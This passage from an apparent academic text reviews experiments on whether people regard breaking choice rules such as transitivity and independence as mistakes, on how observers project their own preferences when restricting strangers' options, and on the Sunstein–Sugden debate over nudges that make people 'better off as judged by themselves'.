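One conflict involved a black gamble with a 20% chance of $10, a grey one with a 40% chance of $6, and a white one with a 20% chance of $7. A participant might choose black when all three were available, but grey when only black and grey were. White is plainly worse than black, and its presence may make black look better. But the participant had endorsed a rule that her choice shouldn't depend on whether an option she doesn't choose is available. One screen showed her endorsement, both choices, and a note on what she would have chosen under the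 rule. She could then change her endorsement or either choice, or leave them all as they were.

The table shows how people dealt with 468 such conflicts. It leaves out the few cases in which people changed their gambles without removing the conflict, or both changed their gambles and dropped the rule.

| Rule | What it requires | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
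| Consistency | Choose the same way whenever the same choice comes up | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevance of unchosen options | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | If two gambles share a part, don't change your choice when another shared part replaces it | 55% | 0% | 41% |
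| Independence | Don't change your choice when both gambles are mixed equally with a third | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Pick the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it after seeing the conflict, because by then she knows more about what the rule implies. People changed their gambles in nearly half of the conflicts and withdrew their endorsement of the rule in about one in eight.

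More than a third of the conflicts remained. Some people may have wanted to keep both the rule and the exception. Others were probably tired. In a second version of the experiment, which charged people $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

### Whether people revised because they wanted to

A person who changes her choice in front of a researcher may be correcting a mistake or may be embarrassed to look inconsistent. The opposite rules give a rough estimate of how often people revise for reasons other than a rule's appeal. When people had endorsed one of the opposite rules and then broken it, they changed their gambles to fit it in 20% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 35%. So some people adjust their choices to fit a rule that makes little sense, though less often than for the real rules.

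The difference in how often people revised their choices disappeared when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the independence rule on 500 people online. Participants still endorsed the rule more often than its opposite (75% against 25%), but people who broke either one changed their gambles in 31% of conflicts. Changing a gamble to follow independence is therefore weak evidence that the person wanted to follow that rule in particular.

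The online participants also took a short test of whether they stop to check an answer that seems obvious. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit the independence rule as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. This is some evidence against the view that people side with Savage once they think carefully. People who find a choice hard may also be glad to have a rule that settles it. One participant said that the gambles they switched were the ones they had found most troubling to choose.

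Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. They got the same overall figures, but objected that the method had counted a person with ten conflicts ten times as much as a person with one, and a rule that came up in four gambles more than a rule that came up in one. After they corrected for this, there were only two rules, transitivity and the irrelevance of unchosen options, for which people were clearly more willing to change their gambles than for the rule's opposite.

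They conclude that people do not regard breaking the other four rules as a mistake. That is too strong, at least for consistency, because people who broke that rule changed their gambles 79% of the time, more than for any other rule. The comparison fails because few people had endorsed the opposite of consistency, which left only seven conflicts to compare with. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger for independence, since people in the laboratory often left those conflicts unresolved and the larger online study found no difference either.

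Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 Americans to test one rule, the irrelevance of unchosen options. Those who had endorsed and broken the rule changed their gambles to fit it 21% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The corresponding laboratory figures were 71% and 17%. The experiment replicated the earlier result, but most people who broke the rule did not correct themselves. Just over half of the participants also endorsed the opposite rule, so many may not have understood what they were agreeing to. The online experiment did not test transitivity, so the evidence on that rule still comes from the original 110 people.

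One explanation for the differences between rules is that some are harder to apply. You can easily see that you picked black on one screen and grey on another, but to see that you have broken independence, you have to work out what happens when one gamble is the prize in another. Someone who leaves such a conflict alone may disagree with the rule, as Allais did, or may not see the problem, and we can't tell which from her refusal to revise.

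### Counting people who never accepted the rule

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original experiment had made the rules look too attractive. A sensible rule looks better next to its absurd opposite, and participants were shown no reason why anyone might want to break it. The original experiment had also offered revisions only to people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it, so its results left out anyone who disliked a rule from the start and was happy to have broken it.

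Their own experiment, at the University of Bonn, left out the opposite rules and called the real ones "choice assistants". It tested four rules, but not independence or the irrelevance of unchosen options. Most participants saw gambles laid out by the number drawn, as in Tom's table, which makes it easy to see what you might miss out on. Everyone then reviewed all of their choices, including the ones that followed the rules.

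Endorsement fell to 61% on average, ranging from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues classed a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person later changed her choices to follow the rule and endorsed it at the end. They classed it as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it at the end. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. The share was 73% for transitivity, even though it is one of the two rules that did best in the reanalysis by Bayle and colleagues.

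Much of this disagreement comes from whom the researchers count. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had not endorsed the rule at the start, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for stochastic dominance.

These people can reasonably be included, because a person who rejects a rule is relevant to whether people accept it. But the definition of "intentional" is generous. Someone who declined a rule, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything counts as having broken it on purpose, and a violation can count as a mistake only if the person goes back and changes something. Declining a rule also may not mean rejecting it. A person who agrees with transitivity may prefer to make her own choices because she expects to follow it anyway.

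The way the researchers displayed the gambles affected how often people broke the rules. About half of the participants (52%) broke stochastic dominance at least once when they could see which numbers paid what. In one of the choices, both gambles offered a 20% chance of €30, but the better one offered a 42% chance of €9 and the worse one a 38% chance. Otherwise they paid nothing. On a fifth of the numbers, the better gamble paid nothing while the worse one paid €30, so a person who dreads regret might choose the worse one. When another 112 people saw only lists of prizes and chances, none broke the rule.

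For the other three rules, the plain lists changed how often people broke them but had little effect on the share who did so intentionally, which was 71% to 87% with the lists and 73% to 91% with the fuller displays. The display therefore doesn't explain why the two teams reached different conclusions. The difference probably has more to do with how they presented the rules and whom they counted.

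### What consistency leaves out

Someone can follow all six rules and still choose badly by their own values. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit chooses a cigarette over $1, $2 or $3, but not over $4, every day. His choices are consistent, so an experimenter who looks only for broken rules would find nothing to show him. Breaking a rule may also do little harm. Tom may break transitivity for the rest of his life and lose only a few euros.

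The rules concern whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, so they would apply equally well to a generous person and a miser. The stakes were also low. Participants in the original laboratory study earned about $14 on average, and nobody had to reconsider a friendship, a career or a religion. People may be more willing to correct a gamble than a choice they have built their lives around. In a survey about a more important decision, how to invest retirement savings, the economists Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball showed people that they had answered the same question differently when it was worded differently. On average, people revised their answers towards the independence rule. But this survey was also about money, and it provides little evidence about whether people were saving for the right things.

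### Three tests for an improvable choice

Bernheim and colleagues looked for signs of a bad choice that don't depend on the chooser breaking a rule. They call a choice *improvable* if someone with the same information, who knew exactly what the chooser cared about and could always work out the best option, would have chosen differently for her. Improvable choices include more than mistakes. A shopper who always buys the same rice to avoid comparing twenty prices may be using her time sensibly, but a friend who has already compared them could still choose better for her.

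Researchers tried three ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They applied all three to the Allais pattern and to people's caution about small gambles. The main experiment offered people a choice between a gamble and a safe sum. The safe sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payout half the time and a dollar less the other half. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the safe sum 50% of the time, but people took it 74% of the time. They chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often when the researchers cut the chance of winning with each option to a fifth of what it had been, which is the Allais pattern.

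One test for error is whether the person misunderstood the options. Participants filled in a table showing what each ticket in a bag would pay and how likely they were to draw it. They made mistakes in 11% of the tables for gambles. If misunderstanding caused caution and the Allais pattern, both should have been weaker among people who filled in the table correctly, but both were stronger. By this test, neither pattern looks like an error.

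But the test misses some errors. The researchers also offered choices without any risk, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount but people had to calculate it. One bag might pay $23 and the other 0.8 × $30, which is $24, so anyone who wants more money should take the second. About a quarter of the people who chose the smaller sum had filled in the table correctly. Some of them may have distrusted their arithmetic and chosen the sum they didn't have to calculate.

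Another test is how confident people were in their choices, which they rated from 0 to 100. When they rated their confidence below 50, they took the safe sum only 43% of the time, compared with 78% for other choices, and the Allais pattern was reversed. If low confidence is a sign of error, the people making errors were the ones who took the gamble.

The remaining test is whether the same pattern appears where it is plainly an error. When people chose between bags without any risk, they took the sum that needed no calculation 64% of the time, although it was larger only half the time. They also reproduced most of the Allais pattern. An observer could infer that people are confused in the same way about real gambles, which would make both caution and the Allais pattern errors. This inference is the opposite of what the confidence test implies.

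Bernheim and colleagues traced the conflict to problems with both tests. They asked 600 new participants why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the gambles, the most important reason, or one tied for it, was that the option they had picked might turn out badly. A person can say this about a bet she is glad to have made. Only 22% of the gambles had a top reason suggesting that the participant could have chosen better, such as not having understood the options.

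The pattern test went wrong because some people mistook the riskless bags for gambles. Those who made this error in their tables took the "safe" sum 71% of the time and showed a strong Allais pattern. Everyone else took it 53% of the time and showed almost no such pattern. Both patterns stayed strong with real gambles, however the researchers presented them. So people were mostly applying their ordinary attitudes to risk where there was none, which is no reason to think those attitudes are mistaken.

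The misunderstanding test is therefore the most trustworthy of the three, though also the narrowest. Bernheim and colleagues think it is worse for a test to label a good choice a mistake than to miss a bad one, because a government might use the result to overrule a choice that was right for the person who made it. A test that misses errors can be combined with others. These tests give no good reason to call caution about small gambles an error, but they don't prove that it is wise.

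### Whether evidence could show that a goal is mistaken

All three tests check for problems in how people understand their options or choose among them. Bernheim and colleagues also consider whether a person could get her goals wrong, and they doubt that any evidence could prove it. Their example is the claim that people drink too much sugary soda because they give too little weight to their health. A critic might show that drinkers care about their health but never think of it at the shop, that they underestimate the risk of diabetes, or that they don't realise what living with it is like. Each of these would be a good reason to think they drink too much, but each describes a failure to understand or consider the consequences. If a woman knows all of this and still thinks the soda is worth it, the critic can't prove her wrong by repeating facts she already accepts.

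This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it doesn't show that all goals are equally good. Someone who believes in objective benefit can still say that the woman should care more about her health, but they will have to defend that claim with a philosophical argument.

These experiments are harder to interpret when someone hasn't decided how much her health matters to her. She might drink soda every evening and regret it every morning. An experimenter could show her the conflict and ask her to resolve it, but if she answers one way at breakfast and the other way at dinner, the experimenter can't tell which answer reflects her own values.

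## Experiments on how observers judge and decide for other people

An observer who can't tell which of a woman's answers reflects her values can use what he would want in her place as further evidence. Psychologists call it *projection* when people attribute their own values or preferences to someone else, or judge that person by them, and have often treated it as a bias. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed thought most others would agree too, and students who refused thought most would refuse. Ross named this tendency the *false consensus effect*.

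### When projection is reasonable

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that some projection is good reasoning. Suppose Nadia has to guess whether a stranger would rather have €15 in six months or €5 today, and she hasn't yet thought about which she would prefer herself. For all she knows, any share of people might be patient, from nobody to everybody, so the chance that the stranger is patient is 1/2. Then she thinks about the choice and finds that she would wait. This is some evidence that patience is common, because she is more likely to be patient herself if most people are. If s is the share of patient people, her confidence in each value of s should now be proportional to s, and her estimate rises to

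∫₀¹ s × 2s ds = 2/3.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for any number of people:

estimate = (patient people she knows of + 1) / (people she knows of + 2).

When she knows only about herself, this is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3. An impatient man in her position should conclude that the stranger is probably impatient, so the two would disagree without either having made a mistake.

This defence justifies only a limited amount of projection. Under Dawes's rule, Nadia should give her own preference no more weight than anyone else's. If she learns that 30 of 98 other people are patient, her estimate should be about 32% if she includes herself and 31% if she doesn't. If she learns what the stranger prefers, her own preference shouldn't affect her estimate at all. In either case, she can't infer from her own preference whether the stranger *ought* to wait.

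People often project more than this. In 1994, the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found that people kept giving their own answers extra weight after learning how others had answered.

### Limiting what other people can choose

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied what people do when they can restrict a stranger's options. At a laboratory in Cologne, 303 observers each decided which payments a later participant (the chooser) could pick from. The table shows one of the menus and how often observers removed each option.

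| Option | Today | In six months | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | €0 | €15 | 6% |
| Middle | €3 | €10 | 9% |
| Impatient | €5 | €1 | 32% |

Observers had to leave at least one option available. They could also write the chooser a message or put a warning next to an option, so they didn't need to remove anything just to express disapproval. The chooser ranked all three options without knowing which remained, then received the highest-ranked one that did. Removing an option therefore couldn't spare the chooser temptation. The observer's pay didn't depend on what the chooser received.

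Across all the menus, 45% of observers imposed a minimum level of patience, and 38% never removed anything. Observers removed impatient options more often when impatience cost the chooser more money. "I wanted to protect him from himself," one explained. When observers had restricted a menu, they said 65% of the time that the smaller menu was better for the chooser. About a quarter of the time they said it was worse, so not every restriction was paternalistic.

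Some people might restrict others because they enjoy control, or because they feel they should do something in an experiment. To test for these motives, the researchers replaced the delayed payment with tokens that each chooser could exchange for euros at a rate only he knew. The best option depended on that rate, so observers had no reason to disapprove of what a chooser wanted. Observers restricted the menu and called the restriction helpful in 12% of these rounds, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones.

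The observers seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, not just of giving in to the temptation of immediate money, which economists often cite to justify restrictions like these. When the researchers delayed every payment by a week, the observers expected choosers to be more patient but didn't remove fewer options.

But observers did care what choosers wanted. In some rounds, they learned how choosers had described themselves, and they set tighter limits for impatient people who said they often regretted their decisions than for those who said they were happy as they were. This is consistent with observers relying at least partly on an internal standard.

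### Projecting mistakes and projecting ideals

In most rounds the observers knew nothing about the chooser, so they may have had to rely on their own weaknesses or ideals. A man who eats too many biscuits might keep them away from his guests because he assumes they have the same weakness, which Ambuehl and colleagues call projecting one's mistakes. A man who thinks biscuits are bad for people, and rarely eats them, might keep them away for that reason, which is projecting his ideals. The most impatient observers should have set the strictest limits if they were projecting their mistakes, and the most patient should have if they were projecting their ideals.

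Among observers who ever restricted anyone, the most patient allowed choosers to take about €1 less today than the least patient did. The researchers had measured observers' own patience several days before the laboratory session, with different questions, to make it hard for observers to copy their earlier answers. The difference is evidence of projected ideals only if people who choose patiently tend to have patient ideals, which seems likely.

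Observers who never removed anything held similar views to those who did about what was good for other people. When the researchers made everyone pick one option for the chooser, both groups' picks were related to their own patience in much the same way. One observer who never removed anything said, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

Ambuehl and colleagues say that people who project their ideals act as if others share those ideals, or ought to. Dawes's argument could excuse an observer who thinks others share her ideals, but not one who thinks they ought to. The experiment does not fully separate these two beliefs. The least patient observers expected choosers to take about €1.30 more today than the most patient observers expected, and these expectations strongly predicted the limits observers set. When the researchers took expectations into account,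 an observer's own patience made about half as much difference to the limits. In an analysis that also corrected for measurement error, it made no reliable difference.

Much of the projection may therefore have come from mistaken guesses about what people wanted. But observers adjusted their guesses less than Dawes's rule requires. Telling them how other people had chosen, or how a particular chooser described himself, didn't weaken the link between the observers' own patience and the limits they set.

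The researchers also asked their German participants about policies that would apply to other people, including taxes in Switzerland. Smokers were less likely to support a higher tobacco tax, and people who binge drank more often were less likely to support a higher alcohol tax. If heavy drinkers had assumed that other people make the same mistakes they do, they should have been more likely to support the alcohol tax. Drinkers and non-drinkers may also disagree about whether such taxes work. A follow-up survey in the United States that accounted for these beliefs found the same pattern for alcohol taxes and compulsory retirement saving, but no clear pattern for taxes on sugary drinks or limits on expensive loans.

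### When the observer knows what the chooser wants

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) tested Dawes's defence more directly by telling observers what the chooser wanted. The choosers had to pick between a sure sum and a lottery that paid more on average but had a 20% chance of paying nothing. One chooser didn't know the odds. Grossmann told each of 600 student observers which option this chooser would pick if he knew the odds, and let them either impose an option or leave the decision to him. An observer who wanted to follow his informed preference could give him that option.

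Of the 600 observers, 188 imposed an option on the chooser. They were 25 percentage points more likely to impose the sure sum if it was the chooser's informed preference, and 13 points more likely if they preferred it themselves. The 13-point difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with the observer's preference mattering as much as the chooser's.

Grossmann also fitted a model in which observers give some weight to their own preference and the rest to the chooser's. When observers knew the chooser's preference, the estimated weight on their own was 0.43 (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64). When they had to guess the preference of a similar chooser, it was 0.29 (0.08 to 0.51). If observers had used their own preferences only as evidence of the chooser's, the weight should have fallen to zero once they knew what the chooser wanted. There is no sign that it fell, though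 the ranges are too wide to show that it rose. Grossmann also cites a 2023 experiment by Buckle and Luhan in which observers imposed their own attitude to risk even though they knew the chooser's.

Projection doesn't explain all of the observers' decisions. Observers who intervened imposed the sure sum 80% of the time when they and the chooser both preferred it, but imposed the lottery only 52% of the time when both preferred the lottery. In the other 48% of those cases, they took away a lottery that they would have chosen themselves and knew the chooser would want.

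Grossmann suggests that some options seem more respectable to impose, perhaps because nobody could regret them. An observer who forces a lottery on someone may feel responsible if it pays nothing. Only 23 observers were in this position, so the 52% is a rough figure. Still, an observer who avoids projecting her own tastes may follow a general idea of what is prudent to do with other people's money instead of following the chooser's tastes.

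### Deciding for people unlike oneself

Dawes's argument also implies that people should project more onto those who resemble them, because their own preferences are then better evidence of the other person's. Brütt and Ernst (2025), in *Far from free*, tested this with a representative sample of 600 Americans. Each observer picked the four traits most important to their identity from a list of eight, which included religion, age, education and politics. They then set options for two strangers, one from the tenth of choosers most like them on those traits and one from the tenth least like them. The experiment used the Cologne menus, with amounts in pounds.

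Observers removed about a quarter of the options, about equally often for both strangers. They correctly saw the similar stranger as more likely to share their level of patience, and Brütt and Ernst found no clear sign that observers exaggerated the difference between the strangers. This gives Dawes some support, since people seem to have a reasonable sense of when they are a good guide to somebody else.

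But their expectations didn't fully explain the limits they set for dissimilar strangers. Among observers with the same expectations, the most patient allowed a dissimilar stranger to take £0.16 less today than the least patient did, but were no stricter with a similar stranger. Expectations had a larger effect (£0.44 for dissimilar strangers and £0.88 for similar ones). Observers apparently tried to give people like themselves what they thought those people wanted, but relied a little more on their own idea of a good choice when the stranger was unlike them. They were also about 5 percentage points less likely to say that a restriction was good for the stranger when the stranger was dissimilar.

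The £0.16 is small and could just about be due to chance. The evidence that the effect differs between similar and dissimilar strangers is stronger, although it comes from an analysis that Brütt and Ernst had not planned. If the result holds up, government or charity staff who have little in common with the people they serve may be the most likely to impose their own preferences, even though they have the least reason to use those preferences as a guide.

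### How many people are willing to intervene

People often disagree about whether to interfere because they disagree about whether someone is making a mistake. *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) removed this source of disagreement in two experiments with about 14,000 Americans. Each participant read about a real person who was about to choose a 50% chance of $10 over a sure $4. She had the odds wrong, and would have preferred the $4 if she had known them. Some participants could take away her choice and give her the $4. Others could tell her the correct odds and let her choose. She would end up with the $4 either way, so participants who cared only about the result should have been as willing to take away her choice as to tell her the odds.

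In the first experiment, about 32% of participants were willing to take away her choice, and 87% were willing to tell her the odds. It made little difference whether she had done the sums wrong or received bad information. Republicans and other participants made very similar decisions.

In the second experiment, the researchers also asked a separate group to give her either the $4 or the gamble, without the option of letting her choose. Seventy percent gave her the $4. The researchers compared the groups to estimate how common four attitudes were.

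| Attitude | Would impose the $4 | Would tell her the odds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| She should get what she prefers, even if that means taking away her choice | Yes | Yes | 35.4% |
| She should get what she prefers, but only by choosing it herself | No | Yes | 34.4% |
| The gamble is better for her | No | No | 17.5% |
| The gamble is better for her, but she should still know the odds | No | Yes | 12.7% |

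Each participant made only one decision, so the researchers inferred these types from differences between groups rather than observing them in individuals. For example, 82.5% of participants in this experiment would tell her the odds, so the other 17.5% would not.

The 30% who gave her the gamble knew that she wouldn't want it if she understood it. Some may have misunderstood the description. Others may have thought they were doing her a favour, since the gamble pays $5 on average. People who said they liked taking risks were less likely to give her the $4, which suggests that some participants were projecting even though they had been told what she preferred.

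Observers in Grossmann's experiments also restricted choosers less when the choosers knew what they were choosing. In the larger experiment, 22% imposed an option on a chooser who didn't know the odds, and 8% on one who did. About 80% told a chooser the odds when they had the chance. Observers were less likely to tell the chooser if they thought ignorance would push him towards the option they preferred themselves. Grossmann estimates that about 3% deliberately kept the chooser ignorant and then intervened.

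The preference for gentle interventions extends well beyond Germany and the United States. In *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries and found that people generally preferred policies that leave others free to choose over policies that restrict them. The results varied a great deal between and within countries, and the preference was stronger where people had more economic security and democracy was better established. According to the study's registration (Bartling 2022, *Paternalistic Preferences Across the World*), participants said how far they supported government interventions of one kind or the other, rather than making a decision for a real person as in the American experiments. Someone who distrusts their government might therefore reject a policy but still impose the same restriction on a relative.

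### Which side of a person is really theirs

All of these experiments gave the chooser a fairly clear preference. Someone's values are harder to follow when the person is conflicted, as in Scott Alexander's example of a religious man in the 1950s who was attracted to men and wanted not to be. An observer using an internal standard first has to decide whether to follow the man's attraction or his wish not to have it.

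In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. For example, people tended to say that a neglectful father's true self had come out when he became caring, but were more reluctant to say this of a caring father who became neglectful.

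People who disagree about morality also disagree about other people's true selves. In one story, Mark believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction was part of who he really was. Readers' answers depended on whether they approved of an impulse, and it made little difference whether the impulse was a feeling or a belief. So liberals weren't answering this way because they think feelings reveal more of the true self than beliefs do.

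In 2018, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found the same tendency to see the true self as good among people in the United States, Colombia, Russia and Singapore. It appeared even among Americans with a low opinion of human nature. The study is better evidence for the general tendency than for the political disagreement about Mark, because it used changes that most people would call good or bad.

Moral approval also affects what people think someone values. Knobe and the philosopher Erica Roedder wrote about George, who believes he should favour his own race but feels guilty when he harms people of other races, and sometimes acts on that guilt. Readers were fairly willing to say that George values racial equality. In another version, George believes in equality but feels drawn towards favouring his own race, and readers were less willing to say that he values favouring it. If a value is something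 a person cares about on reflection, the first George doesn't value equality, because on reflection he rejects it. Davidson thought an interpreter must start by assuming that a stranger loves the good, and these readers seem to have assumed this using their own idea of the good.

In *True Happiness* (2017), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues found that people were less willing to call someone happy if they thought that person's life was immoral. Researchers who study happiness showed the same effect. The effect wasn't due to participants thinking that immoral people felt worse. Perhaps "happy" in everyday speech partly means "living well", in which case nobody has made a factual error. If so, a visitor who says that the woman at the temple isn't really happy may only be saying that he disapproves of her life.

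This is more troubling than projection in the money experiments, because an observer can't correct it by asking the person what he wants. Mark would truthfully report both the belief and the attraction. A liberal and a conservative trying to respect Mark's values could give him opposite advice, and both would think they were using an internal standard. A doctor who appeals to a patient's true self, as the intern might with Mr. R., could make the same mistake when choosing which parts of the patient's past matter.

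But the disagreement about Mark may be partly factual. A liberal reader might believe that men who suppress their attraction usually end up miserable and later wish they had stopped suppressing it sooner. That is a prediction about what Mark would think of his own life, and evidence could show whether it is right.

### Small sums and short stories

Across the money experiments, many people refuse to take options away from a stranger, even when they have firm views about what the stranger should pick. Those who do intervene generally consider what they know about the stranger, but what they impose is still related to their own preferences. This seems to hold even when they know the stranger's preference, although there is less evidence for this.

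The stakes in these experiments were small. An observer in Cologne who guessed wrong could cost a chooser a few euros, and the researchers carried out only some of the decisions. If a house or a marriage were at stake, observers might try harder to find out what the chooser wants. Or they might feel more responsible and insist on whatever seems safest, as some of Grossmann's observers did over a few euros. High stakes alone don't prevent projection, since relatives and doctors also project when they decide for patients.

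Patience and caution with money are also widely admired, so an observer who imposes them can expect most people to approve. The same observer's response to someone's gift to a temple would be harder to predict, because the chooser's values might be completely unlike his own.

The readers of Mark's story knew only a few sentences about him and had to fill in the rest. A friend of twenty years might rely less on politics and more on what Mark had regretted in the past. Or he might just have more memories from which to pick the ones that supported what he already thought. Neither the stories nor the money experiments tested what happens in an ordinary conversation, where the observer can say what he thinks the other person wants and be corrected.

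## Policies meant to make people better off by their own judgement

A government designing a pension scheme for a million people can't ask each of them what they want and correct its mistakes, as a friend could, and its design will affect what they choose. More employees join a pension if their firm enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than if they have to sign up. Similarly, diners take more of whatever food the cafeteria displays prominently.

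In *Nudge* (2008), Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed using such effects to help people. They defined a *nudge* as a way of arranging a choice that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Reminders, warnings and automatic enrolment are nudges, but taxes and fines are not. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman 2022) points out that this definition would cover slipping Valium into a stingy uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan. Hausman prefers to keep the word for arrangements that use people's usual weaknesses to benefit them. For example, automatic enrolment uses the inertia that keeps employees from joining a pension to keep them in one.

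Shops also nudge their customers, and not for the customers' good. Thaler and Sunstein therefore added the test that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The test is meant to stop planners from imposing their own idea of a good life. If a cafeteria manager who disapproves of meat puts the lentils at the front, and diners take them and wish they hadn't, the nudge fails the test. Thaler later wrote that he and Sunstein only wanted to reduce "what people would themselves call errors". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) adds that the test was never meant to rule out all paternalism. He accepts that nudges are a mild form of means paternalism, and uses the test to limit what a paternalist may aim at.

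### Two readings of the test

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. On the wide reading, a person's own judgement is the choice she would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Nobody has ever been in that state, so a planner has to guess what she would choose. A planner who is sure that fruit is better than cake will guess that she would choose fruit.

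Sugden thinks this happens in the book's discussion of obesity. Thaler and Sunstein cite the health risks and conclude that Americans can't all be choosing the best diet, but they infer a mistake from people's weight without identifying one in anybody's reasoning. They also give the example of someone who eats fatty food for years without any warning signs until he has a heart attack. Sugden calls him Bill and points out that Bill thought all along that he was eating sensibly, so he would not have called his diet an error, though an expert may have known better.

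On the narrow reading, a nudge makes people better off by their own judgement only if they already admit that they are acting against their better judgement. Thaler once noticed his dinner guests filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him at once. This was a nudge because they could still go to the kitchen for more, and their thanks are good evidence that they wanted the bowl removed.

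Sugden doubts that many people are like Thaler's guests. He imagines a questionnaire for an overweight woman who knows what dieticians advise but usually picks the cream cake anyway. She might say that she always means to resist and can't. Or she might say that she loves cake and doesn't care about living to a great age, that she will eat better when she is older, that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives, or that the experts keep changing their minds. Some of these are poor reasons, but she admits to a mistake only if she says she can't resist. Sugden guesses that most people would give one of the other answers, though he has no survey evidence for this.

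There is a middle ground between the two readings. If a doctor had shown Bill his cholesterol results, he might have agreed that his diet was a mistake, without needing unlimited intelligence to see it. A planner who actually finds out what people like Bill say after learning one relevant fact has much better evidence than one who imagines them perfectly rational.

### Sunstein's three kinds of case

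Sunstein replied that the test works well in most cases, because people often already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it. In his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Edna has been meaning for years to join her university's pension scheme and is glad when the university enrols her. Sugden does not dispute these examples.

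Other people have trouble with self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking but can't quit. His government requires cigarette packets to carry pictures of people with lung cancer and other serious illnesses. He can't bear to look at them, so he quits and is glad he did. Sugden agrees that the test makes sense for Ted, but he and Sunstein disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, and 70% said they did.

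In a later reply, Sugden objected that respondents could answer yes because of one small weakness anywhere in their lives. The question also began by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use devices to restrain themselves, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, customers were locking about 3,000 accounts a week. If nobody did it twice, that would be about 6% of users in a year. This is far below 70%, but it probably undercounts people with a problem, because a gambler who can't resist betting may also be unable to make himself press the button.

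The test is hardest to apply when the nudge creates the preference. Suppose an administrator enrols Mary in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less and makes her pay more of her bills before the insurance starts. Mary likes Bronze and has no interest in switching. If the administrator had enrolled her in the more expensive and more generous Gold plan, she would have liked Gold and had no interest in switching either.

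Whether Mary is put in Bronze or Gold, she will say afterwards that she is better off than she would be in the other. A nudge towards either one therefore passes the test of making her better off by her own judgement. Asking her beforehand doesn't settle which is better, because she has no view then.

Sunstein concedes that the test can't determine which of the plans to choose, but he thinks it is still useful because it rules out any plan that Mary would dislike. To choose among the rest, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when nobody has enrolled them in a plan. The administrator could, for instance, find out which plan people of Mary's age and health choose after reading the terms. That would be reasonable evidence about Mary, but it would come from other people's judgements. If the administrator looks directly at her welfare, he needs a view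 of what makes her life go well.

Sugden thinks Sunstein concedes too little. Sunstein assumes that a preference shaped by a nudge will last. Sugden answers with another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor stressed what he could lose without it. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. By the same reasoning, Mary might be content with Bronze until she opens a large hospital bill, and content with Gold until she compares her premiums with a colleague's. After the nudge, she has no settled judgement on which to base the test, so a planner must decide which of her judgements counts.

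### Removing the errors

Many behavioural economists would try to decide by working out Mary's *purified* preference, which is what she would prefer if nothing distorted her judgement. They study a person's choices, pick out the influences they regard as errors, and calculate what the person would have chosen without them. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) describes one such method for choices about risk. The method treats a special dislike of losses as a bias and corrects for it.

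For example, suppose Priya minds losing €100 twice as much as she enjoys winning €100. She turns down a coin toss that would win her €150 or lose her €100, because for her it is worth

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25.

An economist who regards the extra weight on losses as an error takes out the 2:

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 25.

He concludes that Priya would really prefer to take the bet. She could reply that losing money does feel twice as bad to her, and he couldn't use the arithmetic to answer her.

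Sugden and two colleagues say that this method treats a person as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They object that economists have given no independent way to tell the agent from the shell, and that there is no reason to expect consistent preferences once the known errors are gone. For example, a busy diner might take whatever is at the front of the counter because comparing dishes isn't worth her time. She is making no mistake, but her choice still depends on the display, so the manager can't decide how to arrange the food by asking what she would choose if she made no mistakes.

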